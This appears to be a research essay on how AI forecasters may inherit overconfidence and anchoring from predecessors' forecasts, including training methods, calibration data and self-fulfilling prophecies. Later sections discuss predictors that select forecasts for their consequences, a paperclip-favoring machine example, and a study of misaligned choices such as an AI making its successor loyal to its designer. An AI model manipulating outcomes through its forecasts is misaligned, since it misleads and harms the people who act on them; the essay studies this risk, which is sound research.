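Without search, the model scored 0.103, worse than the 0.096 scored by the market price in its prompt (lower is better). The best system in the original ForecastBench paper was also given the price and scored 0.109 on the same questions. Both would have scored better by copying the price. With good search, however, the model improved on the price a lot.

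Alur and colleagues also measured how much their system's forecasts add to the market price in busier markets. They asked about each of 322 markets on five dates, which gave 1,610 questions. The system scored 0.126 and the price scored 0.111. The best mixture gave the system a weight of 33% (95% interval 12 to 47%) and the price 67%, and scored 0.106. With those weights, a price of 80% and a system forecast of 50% combine to about 70%.

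On the 76 ForecastBench questions, the best mixture gave the system 87% of the weight, and adding the price made the result slightly worse. The price probably had little to add because the system's forecast already reflected it. The system's score in that comparison, 0.075, matches the score of the version that had already received the price.

Murphy's results on 200 market questions show how hard it is to improve on the crowd. Copying the crowd estimate, usually a market price, scored 81.5 on the Brier Index. Murphy's full system, which had that estimate in its prompt, scored 83.8, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A simpler version built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the same estimate and web search, scored 78.9, so its research appears to have moved its forecasts away from a more accurate estimate. Making the agent keep structured notes on the evidence raised the score to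 84.2 and made repeated forecasts much more consistent. The notes didn't help GPT-5.4, which scored about 80 with or without them.

Entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Lightning Rod Labs also used the crowd estimate. A successor that has the market price alongside forecasts from Cassi's system and xAI's Grok may therefore treat them as three independent forecasts, even though both systems' forecasts already incorporate the market price.

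In most of these tests, the number came from a market or a human crowd. Alur and colleagues also had a language model read ten forecasts by their own system, along with the reasoning, and combine them into one. This is closer to the position of a successor that finds several AI forecasts. The combined forecast scored 0.1168 on 498 questions, worse than the simple average's 0.1140. The model tended to overweight outliers. When the researchers let it run further searches to settle disagreements, and kept only the revisions it was highly confident about, the score improved to 0.1125. Murphy tried a similar method and found it worse than averaging.

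### Bad numbers and AI labels

The prices and crowd forecasts in these experiments were mostly good, so following them was usually wise. Testing for anchoring requires a number that deserves no weight. Psychologists use an index for this:

(median answer after a high number − median answer after a low number) / (high number − low number).

Suppose researchers show a model either 20% or 80% and tell it that the number is random. If its median forecast is 45% after seeing 20% and 60% after seeing 80%, the index is the 15-point difference between the forecasts divided by the 60-point difference between the numbers shown, or 0.25. A model that ignores the number scores 0.

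*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which even uninformative numbers in a prompt changed language models' estimates. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) tested several remedies. None removed the effect, but having the model reason before answering helped most. Larger models and reasoning models were less susceptible, which suggests the problem may be smaller in current models.

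*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) contains the test most relevant to forecasts. It presents the same numbers to a model but attributes them to either a random generator or a reliable source. A sensible model should ignore the random number and move toward the reliable one, so the test separates anchoring from reasonable trust. No study found so far uses this test on forecasting questions.

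It is also unclear whether models give more weight to forecasts labeled as human or as AI. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models earlier answers to questions on reading comprehension, reasoning and moral judgment. The models followed answers attributed to human experts significantly more than answers attributed to other language models, even when the experts were wrong. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), eight models also rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when the researchers showed the models how an expert and an algorithm had performed and asked them to bet on one, the models chose the algorithm disproportionately often, even when it had clearly done worse.

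AI forecasts often appear next to a record of past performance, so the betting result may be the better guide to how a successor would treat them. We found no direct test, which would show a model the same 80% forecast and the same news and change only whether the label names an AI system or a superforecaster.

### From prompts to training

These experiments on prices, anchors and labels all put the information in the prompt, so they are not evidence about what a successor does after training on old forecasts. A model can check the date of a forecast in its prompt and compare the forecast's reasoning with newer evidence, but after training it may retain only a rough number. Similarly, the models that Mayne and colleagues tested identified false stories as false when the stories were in a prompt, but treated them as true after training on them.

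Anchoring through training could be weaker than anchoring in a prompt, because few forecasts appear in the training data often enough for a model to learn them. For the forecasts it does learn, anchoring could be stronger, because a model that can't trace its starting estimate to an old forecast can't detect that the estimate already reflects the news it is given.

Researchers could measure this with existing tools by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same news articles and adding a predecessor's forecasts to the training text of only one. They would randomly raise some of these forecasts by 20 points, lower others by 20, and leave out all the outcomes. Then they would ask both copies about the events without search. If the answers of the copy that saw the forecasts followed the random changes, it would have learned from the forecast numbers, since nothing in the news could explain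 the difference. Researchers could then put the original articles in both copies' prompts to test for double counting. A model that had learned an 80% forecast based on one of those articles should stay near 80% when it reads the article again, and a move toward 94% would mean it was counting the same news twice.

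## How confidence grows beyond the evidence

Suppose a successor model counts one news report twice and gives a takeover a 94% chance when the evidence supports only 80%. If the takeover goes through, the 94% forecast will score better than an 80% forecast would have. Overconfidence therefore shows up only over many forecasts, when events given a 94% chance happen clearly less than 94% of the time.

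Forecasters can also be far too confident and still be fairly good at judging which outcomes are more likely. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compares a model's stated chances of solving 87 open conjectures in geometry with its results. The stated chances averaged 61.7%, but the model solved only nine problems, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, much worse than the 0.25 it would have received for giving every problem a 50% chance. Yet in about 71% of the possible pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, the model had given the solved one the higher chance.

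Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error. They sort forecasts into groups, usually ten, and find the gap in each group between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. If events given 70% happen 90% of the time, that group's gap is 0.20. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. It does not distinguish overconfidence from excess caution, and chance alone keeps it well above zero in small tests.

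### A record that keeps its hits

A model can learn to be overconfident from the forecasts of a perfectly calibrated predecessor. Suppose the predecessor gives 100 events a 70% chance each, and 70 of them happen. Its developer advertises the successes and newspapers repeat them, but most of the failures go unreported. If all 70 hits but only a quarter of the 30 misses remain on the web, 90.3% of the remaining forecasts came true (70 of 77.5). A successor trained on this text would learn that events an AI gives a 70% chance happen about 90% of the time.

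Training a model to predict the next word pushes it toward overconfidence. In the surviving text, a model that expects success 70% of the time after reading "70%" has an average penalty of 0.44, while one that expects it 90.3% of the time has a penalty of 0.32. But on new questions, such events still happen 70% of the time, so forecasting 90.3% gives an expected Brier score of 0.251. That is slightly worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, and forecasting 70% would score 0.21.

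The general rule is

surviving odds = original odds × (share of hits kept / share of misses kept).

Here the odds rise from 7:3 to 28:3, the same fourfold increase as in the double-counting example. The successor could undo it by dividing the odds by four, but it can't tell from the surviving text that four is the right number.

What goes missing also matters. A developer advertising its record would keep correct calls of both kinds, including events it rightly considered unlikely. News reports favor things that happened, whatever the forecast was:

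| Forecast, and true frequency | Frequency if the record keeps all hits and a quarter of misses | Frequency if it keeps all events that happened and a quarter of those that didn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.7% | 30.8% |
| 30% | 9.7% | 63.2% |
| 70% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| 90% | 97.3% | 97.3% |

Training on the advertised record makes a successor too confident both that some events will happen and that others won't, while training on the news record makes it expect too many events. Both errors make forecasts above 50% too high, so those forecasts alone can't show which error is present.

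No study found so far measures how much more often an AI forecaster's hits survive on the web than its misses. Benchmark archives that publish every forecast should have little of this problem. News is a more likely source, and developers already make training questions from it. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 articles into 52,183 questions. A sample question, made the same way from a later article, asks who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. If parliament had postponed the vote, that question would probably not exist.

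Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that using only news skews the questions. Asking who will do something, rather than whether it will happen, avoids directly teaching a model that reported events always happen. But training only on "who" questions didn't improve the model's yes-or-no forecasts on Metaculus, so they added 2,000 resolved Metaculus questions to the final training set.

### Training on forecasts that beat the crowd

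Developers also select forecasts on purpose. For *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi, Zhang and colleagues had language models write 73,632 forecasts with reasoning, using varied prompts and news articles. They kept forecasts that beat the human crowd's Brier score and fine-tuned GPT-4 to produce similar reasoning and probabilities.

Some forecasts beat the crowd by luck. Suppose the crowd correctly gives 100 events a 70% chance each. The model writes two forecasts for each event, 60% and 80%, without knowing anything the crowd doesn't. The 80% forecast beats the crowd on the 70 events that happen, and the 60% forecast beats it on the other 30. The forecasts selected for beating the crowd average 74%, 4 points too high. If the events instead have a 30% chance and the forecasts are 20% and 40%, the selected ones average 26%. Selecting forecasts by outcome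 therefore pushes them away from 50% even when the model has learned nothing.

Halawi and colleagues anticipated this and took two precautions. They discarded any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's, so a lucky 99% forecast on a 70% question would be dropped. They then averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's. In the example, the training targets become 65% and 75%, and their average falls to 72%, which halves the excess but doesn't remove it. The filters left 13,253 forecasts, and the budget allowed training on the 6,000 most recent.

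The original models were poorly calibrated, but the finished system was well calibrated, with a calibration error about a tenth higher than the crowd's. It's unclear how much the precautions contributed, because the system also averaged several forecasts, and none of the three tests that removed or replaced its parts removed the precautions. The system still hedged when the crowd was nearly certain, possibly because of the model's safety training.

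Both precautions rely on a crowd that doesn't share the model's errors. If most of the crowd's forecasts came from earlier AI models, the precautions would only keep the new model's forecasts close to those of its predecessors.

### Why a large miss must cost more

In theory, a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score should prevent overconfidence without any filters. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 90% scores better than a forecast of 70% by 0.08 when the event happens, and worse by 0.32 when it doesn't. On average, the 90% forecast scores worse by 0.3 × 0.32 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.04.

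If an event happens 70% of the time, a forecast of 90% gets a worse Brier score on average than a forecast of 70%, because it loses four times as much when the event doesn't happen as it gains when the event does. A training method that records only which forecast came closer to the outcome will favor 90%, since that forecast comes closer 70% of the time.

In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) used a method of this kind. Two 14-billion-parameter models wrote pairs of forecasts on 9,427 Polymarket questions, then learned to prefer the forecast in each pair that was closer to the outcome. If an event didn't happen, for example, a forecast of 4% ranked above one of 8%. Turtel and his colleagues note that squaring the errors discourages overconfidence by penalizing large misses more, but squaring doesn't change which of two forecasts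 is closer.

The results look like those of bolder forecasters. After training, DeepSeek-R1 14B came within about 22 percentage points of the outcome on 32.8% of questions, up from 23.2%, but missed by more than about 71 points on 8.5%, up from 7.5%. Overall, its Brier score improved from 0.212 to 0.197. A copy trained with randomized outcomes didn't improve, so the model had learned something from the real outcomes. It's hard to tell from these numbers whether the forecasts became too bold, because a better-informed forecaster would also come close more often.

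Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement-learning method in Levy's thesis, also ignores how far a forecast missed, because it divides by the standard deviation, which makes the 0.08 gain and the 0.32 loss equal. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) tested GRPO on artificial questions whose true probabilities they knew. Standard GRPO pushed forecasts to 1% or 99%, the most extreme available, with a calibration error of 0.239. Without the division, the error was 0.002.

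They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. The calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, although the two versions picked the right side of 50% almost equally often. Once forecasts cluster above 50%, rewards vary more when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the penalty for those misses and training pushes the forecasts even higher. *AlphaBet* (2026) adds that the division can also flatten forecasts or shift probability from one outcome to another, depending on how the rewards vary.

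Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, saw the same thing with real events. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of a model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many at exactly 0 or 100%. In one answer, the model concluded that "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1". Without the division, the share fell to 7.9%, though the model sometimes produced gibberish or switched to Chinese.

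Some rewards don't depend on the model's stated confidence. Chandak and colleagues asked a model for an answer and the probability that it was correct. When they rewarded only correct answers, the stated probabilities became so poor that always stating zero would have scored better. A Brier-style reward fixed this, but the model then answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. Adding the two rewards gave the best results. The reward for a correct answer doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the model still maximizes its expected reward by stating its actual confidence.

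Even a proper scoring rule and a sound training method can't correct for bad outcome data. With the uneven record above, the rule rewards a forecast of 90%, and when publishing a forecast moves the event, it rewards boldness. A successor whose pretraining data included the outcomes can also earn very high rewards with near-certain forecasts, and it may stay that confident on questions whose outcomes weren't in the data. In their reinforcement-learning study, Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once because repetition led to severe overfitting. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* recommends testing models on questions that were still unresolved during training.

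### Calibration before and after training

When researchers avoid these mistakes, training on outcomes usually improves calibration. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B on events that resolved after its original training data ended. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained GPT-OSS-120B with five different proper rules. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let Qwen3.5-35B search for evidence during training. The first row below is the study that removed GRPO's division, in a later version with more training questions:

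| Model | Test questions | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.089 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3-32B | 293 from Metaculus | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-32B | 500 generated from news | 0.173 | 0.060 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 965 generated from news | 0.110 | 0.043 to 0.095 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 265 from Polymarket | 0.185 | 0.128 |

The range of errors for GPT-OSS-120B comes from the choice of scoring rule. The logarithmic score, which penalizes confident misses severely, gave the lowest error. A rule that gives most weight to forecasts near 50% and barely distinguishes 90% from 99% gave the highest. Both rules reward honest forecasts in theory, but training is finite and the rules provide different signals during it. Most rules had only one training run, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

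Some of the improvement may have come from the trained models learning to expect fewer events to happen, rather than from becoming less overconfident. Only 28.5% of the events in the GPT-OSS test happened, and the trained models gave many more low probabilities than the original did.

Afifi and colleagues' model finished slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier score of 0.254 against 0.256, but always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than either model. The questions were hard, since the researchers chose ones that the market hadn't settled, but the market still scored 0.189. Afifi and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 0.128. With 265 questions in ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically show an error of 0.06 or 0.07.

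It is uncertain how far such training carries over to other tasks. Chandak and colleagues found that training on forecasts also improved calibration on tests of facts and science. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), a Brier reward reduced the calibration error on trivia from 0.42 to 0.157, but the error on math problems rose from 0.322 to 0.333. Better calibration doesn't guarantee coherence. Chandak and colleagues' model became worse at giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%, with violations up 46% on one measure.

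A developer could therefore use complete, independent outcomes to correct some of the confidence a successor picked up in pretraining. These experiments didn't start with a model that had learned to trust AI forecasts too much, so they don't show how much of that trust would remain after the correction.

### Text about how AI systems behave

Pretraining text also describes how AI systems act, and models can learn to act the same way. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. For two of the models, the researchers added synthetic articles, stories and textbook passages in which AI systems behaved badly or well. These additions made up about 1% of the training text.

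The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the official goals or to the designer's own. The score is the share of misaligned choices, meaning those that go against what the developers intended:

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Scenarios held back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
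| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a very large effect, even in scenarios that the documents didn't cover, while the bad examples had a small effect that didn't extend to those scenarios. After identical further training in safety and helpfulness, and with a prompt asking for good behavior, the model trained on good examples still took misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one, so a text doesn't always affect the finished model in the obvious way.

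By analogy, a successor trained on thousands of articles about bold, successful AI forecasters might make bolder forecasts. This is a conjecture, because Tice and colleagues measured choices between two actions rather than stated probabilities. The web also contains plenty of text in which chatbots make confident mistakes or decline to predict the future, which could make a successor more cautious.

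Researchers could test the conjecture by adding invented stories about bold AI forecasters to the training of two models. The forecasters would turn out right in one model's stories and wrong in the other's, and neither set would include real events. If the models then differed in confidence on the same new questions, the stories must have caused the difference. Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit by adding documents only in the last tenth of training, so the test wouldn't require training a model from scratch.

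### Whether current models are too sure

Measurements from 2026 disagree on whether models are overconfident. The model that attempted the geometry conjectures was very overconfident, but it was forecasting its own success, which may be a special case. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) cites earlier work by Nel that found frontier models overconfident on 300 Kalshi questions. In the paper's own test, four Claude models without web access gave similar, hedged forecasts on Polymarket questions. They scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), only a little better than the 0.216 from using the overall share of yes answers as the forecast for every question.

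Soccer forecasts show little sign of overconfidence. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports that four AI agents were all underconfident about the result they considered most likely, with calibration errors from 0.068 for Gemini to 0.116 for Claude. But favorites did unusually well in that tournament, and chance could produce errors of this size over only 104 matches. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) reports no consistent bias in the average forecasts of seven models.

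"Underconfident" can also mean giving probabilities that are too low on average, which is different from staying too close to 50%. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) appears to use the word in this sense to describe frontier models judging scientific claims, half of which were supported.

A direct test for hedging is to move every forecast away from 50% and see whether the score improves. Alur and colleagues did this with their system in 2025, and its accuracy improved significantly, so it had been too cautious. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes the same kind of adjustment to another set of AI forecasts, multiplying the log odds by √3, which turns 70% into 81% and 90% into 98%. The Brier score got slightly worse, from 0.152 to 0.154. Language models therefore don't always hedge, so a successor can't safely correct for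 hedging in every AI forecast it reads.

If a predecessor is underconfident, its successor should be more confident. Suppose events that the predecessor gives 70% actually happen 81% of the time. From a complete record, the successor would correctly learn to read "70%" as 81%. If the record included every event that happened but only a quarter of those that didn't, the successor would learn to read "70%" as about 94%.

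## What a predictor does if it believes AI forecasts come true

A successor that treats "70%" as 94% gives its predecessor's forecasts too much weight. It could go further and learn that AI forecasts come true. This would affect its own predictions as well as its reading of old forecasts, because many of the futures it has to predict will include AI forecasters and people who act on their forecasts.

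John Maxwell (2019), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, argued that a predictor that believes AI forecasts come true can make self-fulfilling forecasts by accident. The argument concerns "superpredictors", forecasters whose forecasts always seem to come true. The post continues a discussion of "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", Abram Demski's story about a machine that answers questions about the future. The story's characters disagree about whether a machine built only to be accurate would start to manipulate the world.

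### How the belief changes a forecast

Maxwell explains the argument with two machines, A and B. A has data showing that B is extremely accurate. A forecasts by writing a story about the future, judging how plausible it is, and repeatedly revising it to make it more plausible. Soon an important person will ask B for a forecast and base a decision on the answer.

A's story has to include B's forecast, since it would be implausible for the person not to ask B. Given B's record, a story in which B is wrong also looks implausible, so A changes B's forecast to match the ending. But the person acts on the forecast, so the old ending no longer follows. A then has to change the ending, which requires another new forecast. The revisions stop when B's forecast leads to the ending it predicts, and A gives that ending as its own forecast.

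For this to happen, A needs only a belief about B, not a goal or any knowledge of itself. B could be a competitor's system, an earlier version of A, or AI forecasters in general. It could even be A itself, if A knows itself only as an outside observer would, as a machine that is usually right.

When B publishes a probability, the forecast "comes true" if it equals the event's actual probability after people have read the forecast, as in the proofs by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon. More than one forecast can meet that condition.

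### A bank that can go either way

Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and, as *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts, illustrated it with an invented run on a bank. Imagine a healthy bank whose depositors all read B's forecasts. If B forecasts failure, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. If B forecasts survival, they leave their money where it is and the bank survives. A can imagine four stories:

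| B's forecast | What happens | Is B right? | Does it fit how depositors behave? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure | The bank fails | Yes | Yes |
| Failure | The bank survives | No | No |
| Survival | The bank fails | No | No |
| Survival | The bank survives | Yes | Yes |

Believing that B is always right rules out the two middle stories, as does knowing how depositors behave, but neither is enough for A to predict whether the bank will fail. A also needs to know which forecast B will publish, and should work that out from what B knows and how B works. If B has seen the bank's accounts and rarely forecasts that healthy banks will fail, A should expect the bank to survive.

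A careless search could be worse, because A's answer could depend on its rough first guess. Suppose B publishes the probability that the bank will fail. If it is 20% or more, depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it is lower, they stay, and the bank has a 1% chance of failing for unrelated reasons. If A first guesses that B will publish 15%, A works out that the chance would really be 1%, changes B's forecast to 1% and stops. If A first guesses 25%, the same procedure ends at 100%, so a 10-point difference in the first guess changes the answer by 99 points.

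Choosing the forecast with the better expected score is no safer. A forecast of 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, while a forecast of 100% scores a perfect 0 because the run is then certain to destroy the bank. *Predictors as Agents* describes this preference for futures that are easier to predict, and adds that a complex world probably has a very large number of self-consistent forecasts.

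A vague belief about B's character could also determine which self-fulfilling forecast a predictor makes. Maxwell had offered a $100 prize for a clear account of what might go wrong with such a machine, and a commenter called Bunthut won it with an example. The machine believes that "the metal box on your desk", which is the machine itself, makes whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks how likely their digital records are to survive for 100 years. They will protect the records more or less carefully depending on the answer, so several different answers would come true if given. A low answer makes them buy more paper, and therefore more paperclips, so the machine concludes that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling answer. It then gives that answer, which makes its belief about the box correct.

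Nobody would train a forecaster to believe that about paperclips, but a successor might read many articles about AI systems that correctly warned of disasters and conclude that AI forecasters predict bad outcomes and are right. In the bank example, that belief would be enough to make the successor select the forecast that the bank fails.

A predictor could also answer with a set of values instead of choosing one forecast, as *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes. The set shrinks to an ordinary single estimate when the forecast can't affect the event. For the bank, a range that covers both self-consistent forecasts would run from 1% to 100%, which is honest but too wide to help depositors much.

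*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) makes the more useful suggestion of forecasting the outcome separately for each action people might take. B could publish a 100% chance of failure if depositors withdraw and a 1% chance if they don't. Both numbers stay correct whatever the depositors do after reading them.

This also works when no single forecast is right. In the paper's example, officials order social distancing only if a forecast gives a surge in Covid cases more than a 50% chance, and distancing always prevents the surge. Any single probability of a surge is then wrong, but forecasting a surge without distancing and no surge with it is correct.

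### Whether a model would search this way

In the comments on his post, Maxwell conceded that A might never reach a self-fulfilling forecast. Changing B's forecast to match the ending can make that ending less likely to follow from the forecast, so the story as a whole may not become more plausible. He still expects a good search to find a self-consistent story, because such stories are among the most plausible.

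He also suggests that A could reach the same result by elimination. In beam search, a program develops many candidate stories at once and drops the least likely. Suppose A develops 2,000 stories about the bank, and B forecasts failure in half of them and survival in the other half. All 1,000 failure forecasts come true, as do 990 of the survival forecasts. If A drops the ten stories in which B is wrong, the bank fails in 50.3% of the rest, even though it would have a 99% chance of surviving if B forecast survival.

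Most of that error comes from giving both forecasts equal space. If B forecasts failure for one healthy bank in 100, A should start with 20 failure forecasts and 1,980 survival forecasts. After dropping the stories in which B is wrong, A gives the bank about a 1% chance of failing, when the actual chance is about 2%. In this case, trusting B too much makes A slightly too confident that the bank is safe.

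Language models normally write forward, one word at a time. A model writing the bank's story this way would write B's forecast first and then an ending that fits it. It would exaggerate B's accuracy, but nothing would push B's forecast toward a self-fulfilling one. But models that reason at length before answering can revise their drafts, so they could do what Maxwell describes.

A separate objection is that ordinary training doesn't reward self-fulfilling forecasts. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *Self-supervised learning and manipulative predictions* (2019) describes a model that predicts "potato laws" when the next words in the training text are "corn laws". Training makes "corn" more likely and "potato" less likely, regardless of whether writing "potato" might have changed the law. The commenter expects a model whose output affects its data to settle into the first self-consistent forecasts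 it reaches, not the ones that are easiest to get right.

Maxwell had made a similar point in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019). A stock analyst who notices that publishing a forecast would make it wrong can look for one that would stay right once published, but prediction alone doesn't require this extra step.

Lukas Finnveden replied that this holds only if the data are fixed before training. If a developer publishes a model's forecasts, waits for the outcomes and trains on the results, a model that finds self-fulfilling forecasts will do better than one that doesn't. The training studies in the previous section used recorded outcomes that the models couldn't affect, so his objection doesn't apply to them.

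The objection about training is strong against a machine that seeks out self-fulfilling forecasts to improve its score, but weaker against the superpredictor argument. There, training would only have to teach A that B is accurate, and ordinary text can teach that. The self-fulfilling forecast would then be a side effect of A making its story consistent.

Byrnes describes a reasoning error that could have the same effect. Suppose a model expects forecast X and then realizes that X would cause an unlikely event Y. It should consider Y more likely, but it might consider X less likely instead. If it makes this error with its own forecasts, it is choosing them partly for their consequences. Byrnes expects models to avoid the error more often than not, but sees no way to guarantee it, since people make it all the time.

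### How repetition can favor one outcome

A predictor can also drift into self-fulfilling forecasts without revising any stories. Demski gives the example of someone who keeps asking a machine what they will do next and often does what it predicts. This makes their behavior more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its forecasts make the behavior more regular still.

Vanessa Kosoy gave a mathematical version in a comment on Maxwell's earlier post. The Bayesian predictor in her example, which updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, doesn't know that its forecasts affect outcomes. It estimates how often each of two outcomes occurs, then picks its next forecast at random in those proportions. One forecast always comes true, and the other comes true 99% of the time. For banks, failure would be the forecast that always comes true.

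If the predictor forecasts failure with frequency f, banks fail with frequency

f + 0.01(1 − f),

which is slightly more than f. The predictor therefore raises its estimate and forecasts failure more often. Kosoy shows that it ends up forecasting failure every time, and every bank fails, even though 99% would have survived the opposite forecast.

However, the drift can be too slow to matter much in practice if failure forecasts come true only slightly more reliably than survival forecasts. If the predictor starts out treating every failure rate as equally likely, its expected share of failure forecasts rises from 50% to only about 56% after a million banks. But a large difference could matter quickly, since the share reaches about 93% after 100 banks if only half of the survival forecasts come true.

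### Predictors that model other predictors

Maxwell's A has to predict one other forecaster. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) considers a harder case, in which an advanced language model predicts a world full of predictors that are also predicting each other.

They argue that historical training data can't determine what the model will do. The model's forecasts never affected those data, so training neither rewards nor penalizes taking their effects into account. They say text that a close predecessor influenced is a partial exception, which applies directly to successors. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) also warns that the usual reason for expecting a model to ignore its own influence is weaker when it trains on text that language models wrote or influenced. The effect on the finished model is unclear.

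Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways a model might handle predictors that predict each other. It could follow the chain for a few steps and then guess, so its answer depends on the guess. Or it could look for a forecast that remains true after everyone has reacted to it. They consider the second approach more dangerous, because the most accurate forecasts may describe very predictable worlds, which aren't necessarily good.

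People may not reject a bad self-fulfilling forecast either, for the same reason that the laboratories in Arun's story all sped up. If a trusted model forecasts that a share price will fall, each shareholder is better off selling before the others do. Similarly, depositors who read that their bank will fail are each better off withdrawing their money before the others do.

Having the model assume that nobody will read its forecast doesn't fully solve this. Other predictors may still work out what it would have forecast and publish something similar, and people can act on that. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest asking the model to predict a world with no powerful AI systems at all. That may suit their purpose of getting useful research out of a model, but it's of little use for forecasting what will happen to a real bank whose depositors read AI forecasts.

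### Tests on language models

No study found so far tests the superpredictor argument on a language model, but one supports the idea that a model might know only what an outside observer could know about it. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how models behaved in nine evaluations, such as whether they gave in to pushback, and asked them to predict their own behavior. The correlation between predictions and behavior was only 0.04, where 1 would be perfect. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items. When the models were asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", their answers matched their own behavior just as well, with a correlation of 0.28.

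A model that believes AI forecasters are always right may therefore apply that belief to itself. Blandfort and Pawar also found that training a model on a record of its own behavior could teach it to make some narrow predictions about itself, but that the training changed the behavior the model was predicting.

*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* (2023) describes a test in which a model plays a repeated game where cooperating lowers its reward now but raises it in the next round. A model that learns to cooperate takes account of how its actions affect its own future. The test is relevant to whether models would learn to influence outcomes, but not to what they do when they trust another forecaster.

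A direct test could use an invented bank and an invented AI forecaster. Researchers would tell a model that the forecaster predicts failure for 10% of such banks, that 60% of those banks fail, and that 5% of the others fail. The bank's overall chance of failing is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 10.5%. Some versions would add that the forecaster has a perfect record on the weather, which its forecasts can't influence. That record has no bearing on the bank figures. If the model then ignored every case in which the forecaster is wrong, its estimate of the bank's chance of failing would fall to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.855), or about 6.6%.

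## Whether the error fades or grows over several generations

A successor also publishes forecasts, and later models can train on them. If the successor has learned an error, each new model might reduce it until it no longer matters, or add to it until every forecast is close to 0 or 100%. No study found so far follows real forecasts through several generations of models. The available evidence comes from simple mathematical models, hospital simulations and experiments with retrained language models.

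### The banks over several generations

In the drift example, 100 banks each had an even chance of a takeover. The predecessor published 90% for all of them, and an influence of α = 0.8 raised the share taken over to 82%. If the successor learns this share exactly, it publishes 82% for the next 100 banks, which are just like the first. Then 75.6% of those banks are taken over, so the third model publishes 75.6%. The gap between the forecast and 50% shrinks by a fifth each generation, so it halves about every three generations.

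A model may also exaggerate what it learned, for example because its training text left out most of the failed forecasts. If each model multiplies the gap by a stretch factor s, then

next gap = sα × current gap.

With s = 1.3, the successor sees 82% but publishes 91.6%.

| Model | α = 0.8, s = 1 | α = 0.8, s = 1.3 | α = 1, s = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predecessor | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| First successor | 82% | 91.6% | 90% |
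| Second successor | 75.6% | 93.3% | 90% |
| Third successor | 70.5% | 95.0% | 90% |
| Sixth successor | 60.5% | 100% | 90% |

The error grows whenever sα is above 1. In the middle column sα is 1.04, so the error grows slowly, but the forecast still reaches 100% at the sixth successor and stays there, although only 90% of the takeovers happen.

In the last column, events happen with whatever probability the model publishes, so the outcomes never correct the error. With only 100 banks per generation, though, the share of takeovers would rarely be exactly 90%. Each model would inherit the previous generation's random deviation, and the forecasts would get stuck at 0 or 100%, typically after dozens of generations.

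A developer who compared the generations by Brier score would prefer the models whose error was growing. The expected score worsens from 0.154 to 0.189 and then 0.211 as the error fades in the first column, and it improves to 0.10 as the error grows in the second.

These numbers are only an illustration. They assume that every generation faces new banks with the same even chance, that readers react equally strongly to every model, and that each model learns only from a complete record of its immediate predecessor. Nobody has measured α or s for a real series of forecasters, and 0.8 is probably far too high for most questions.

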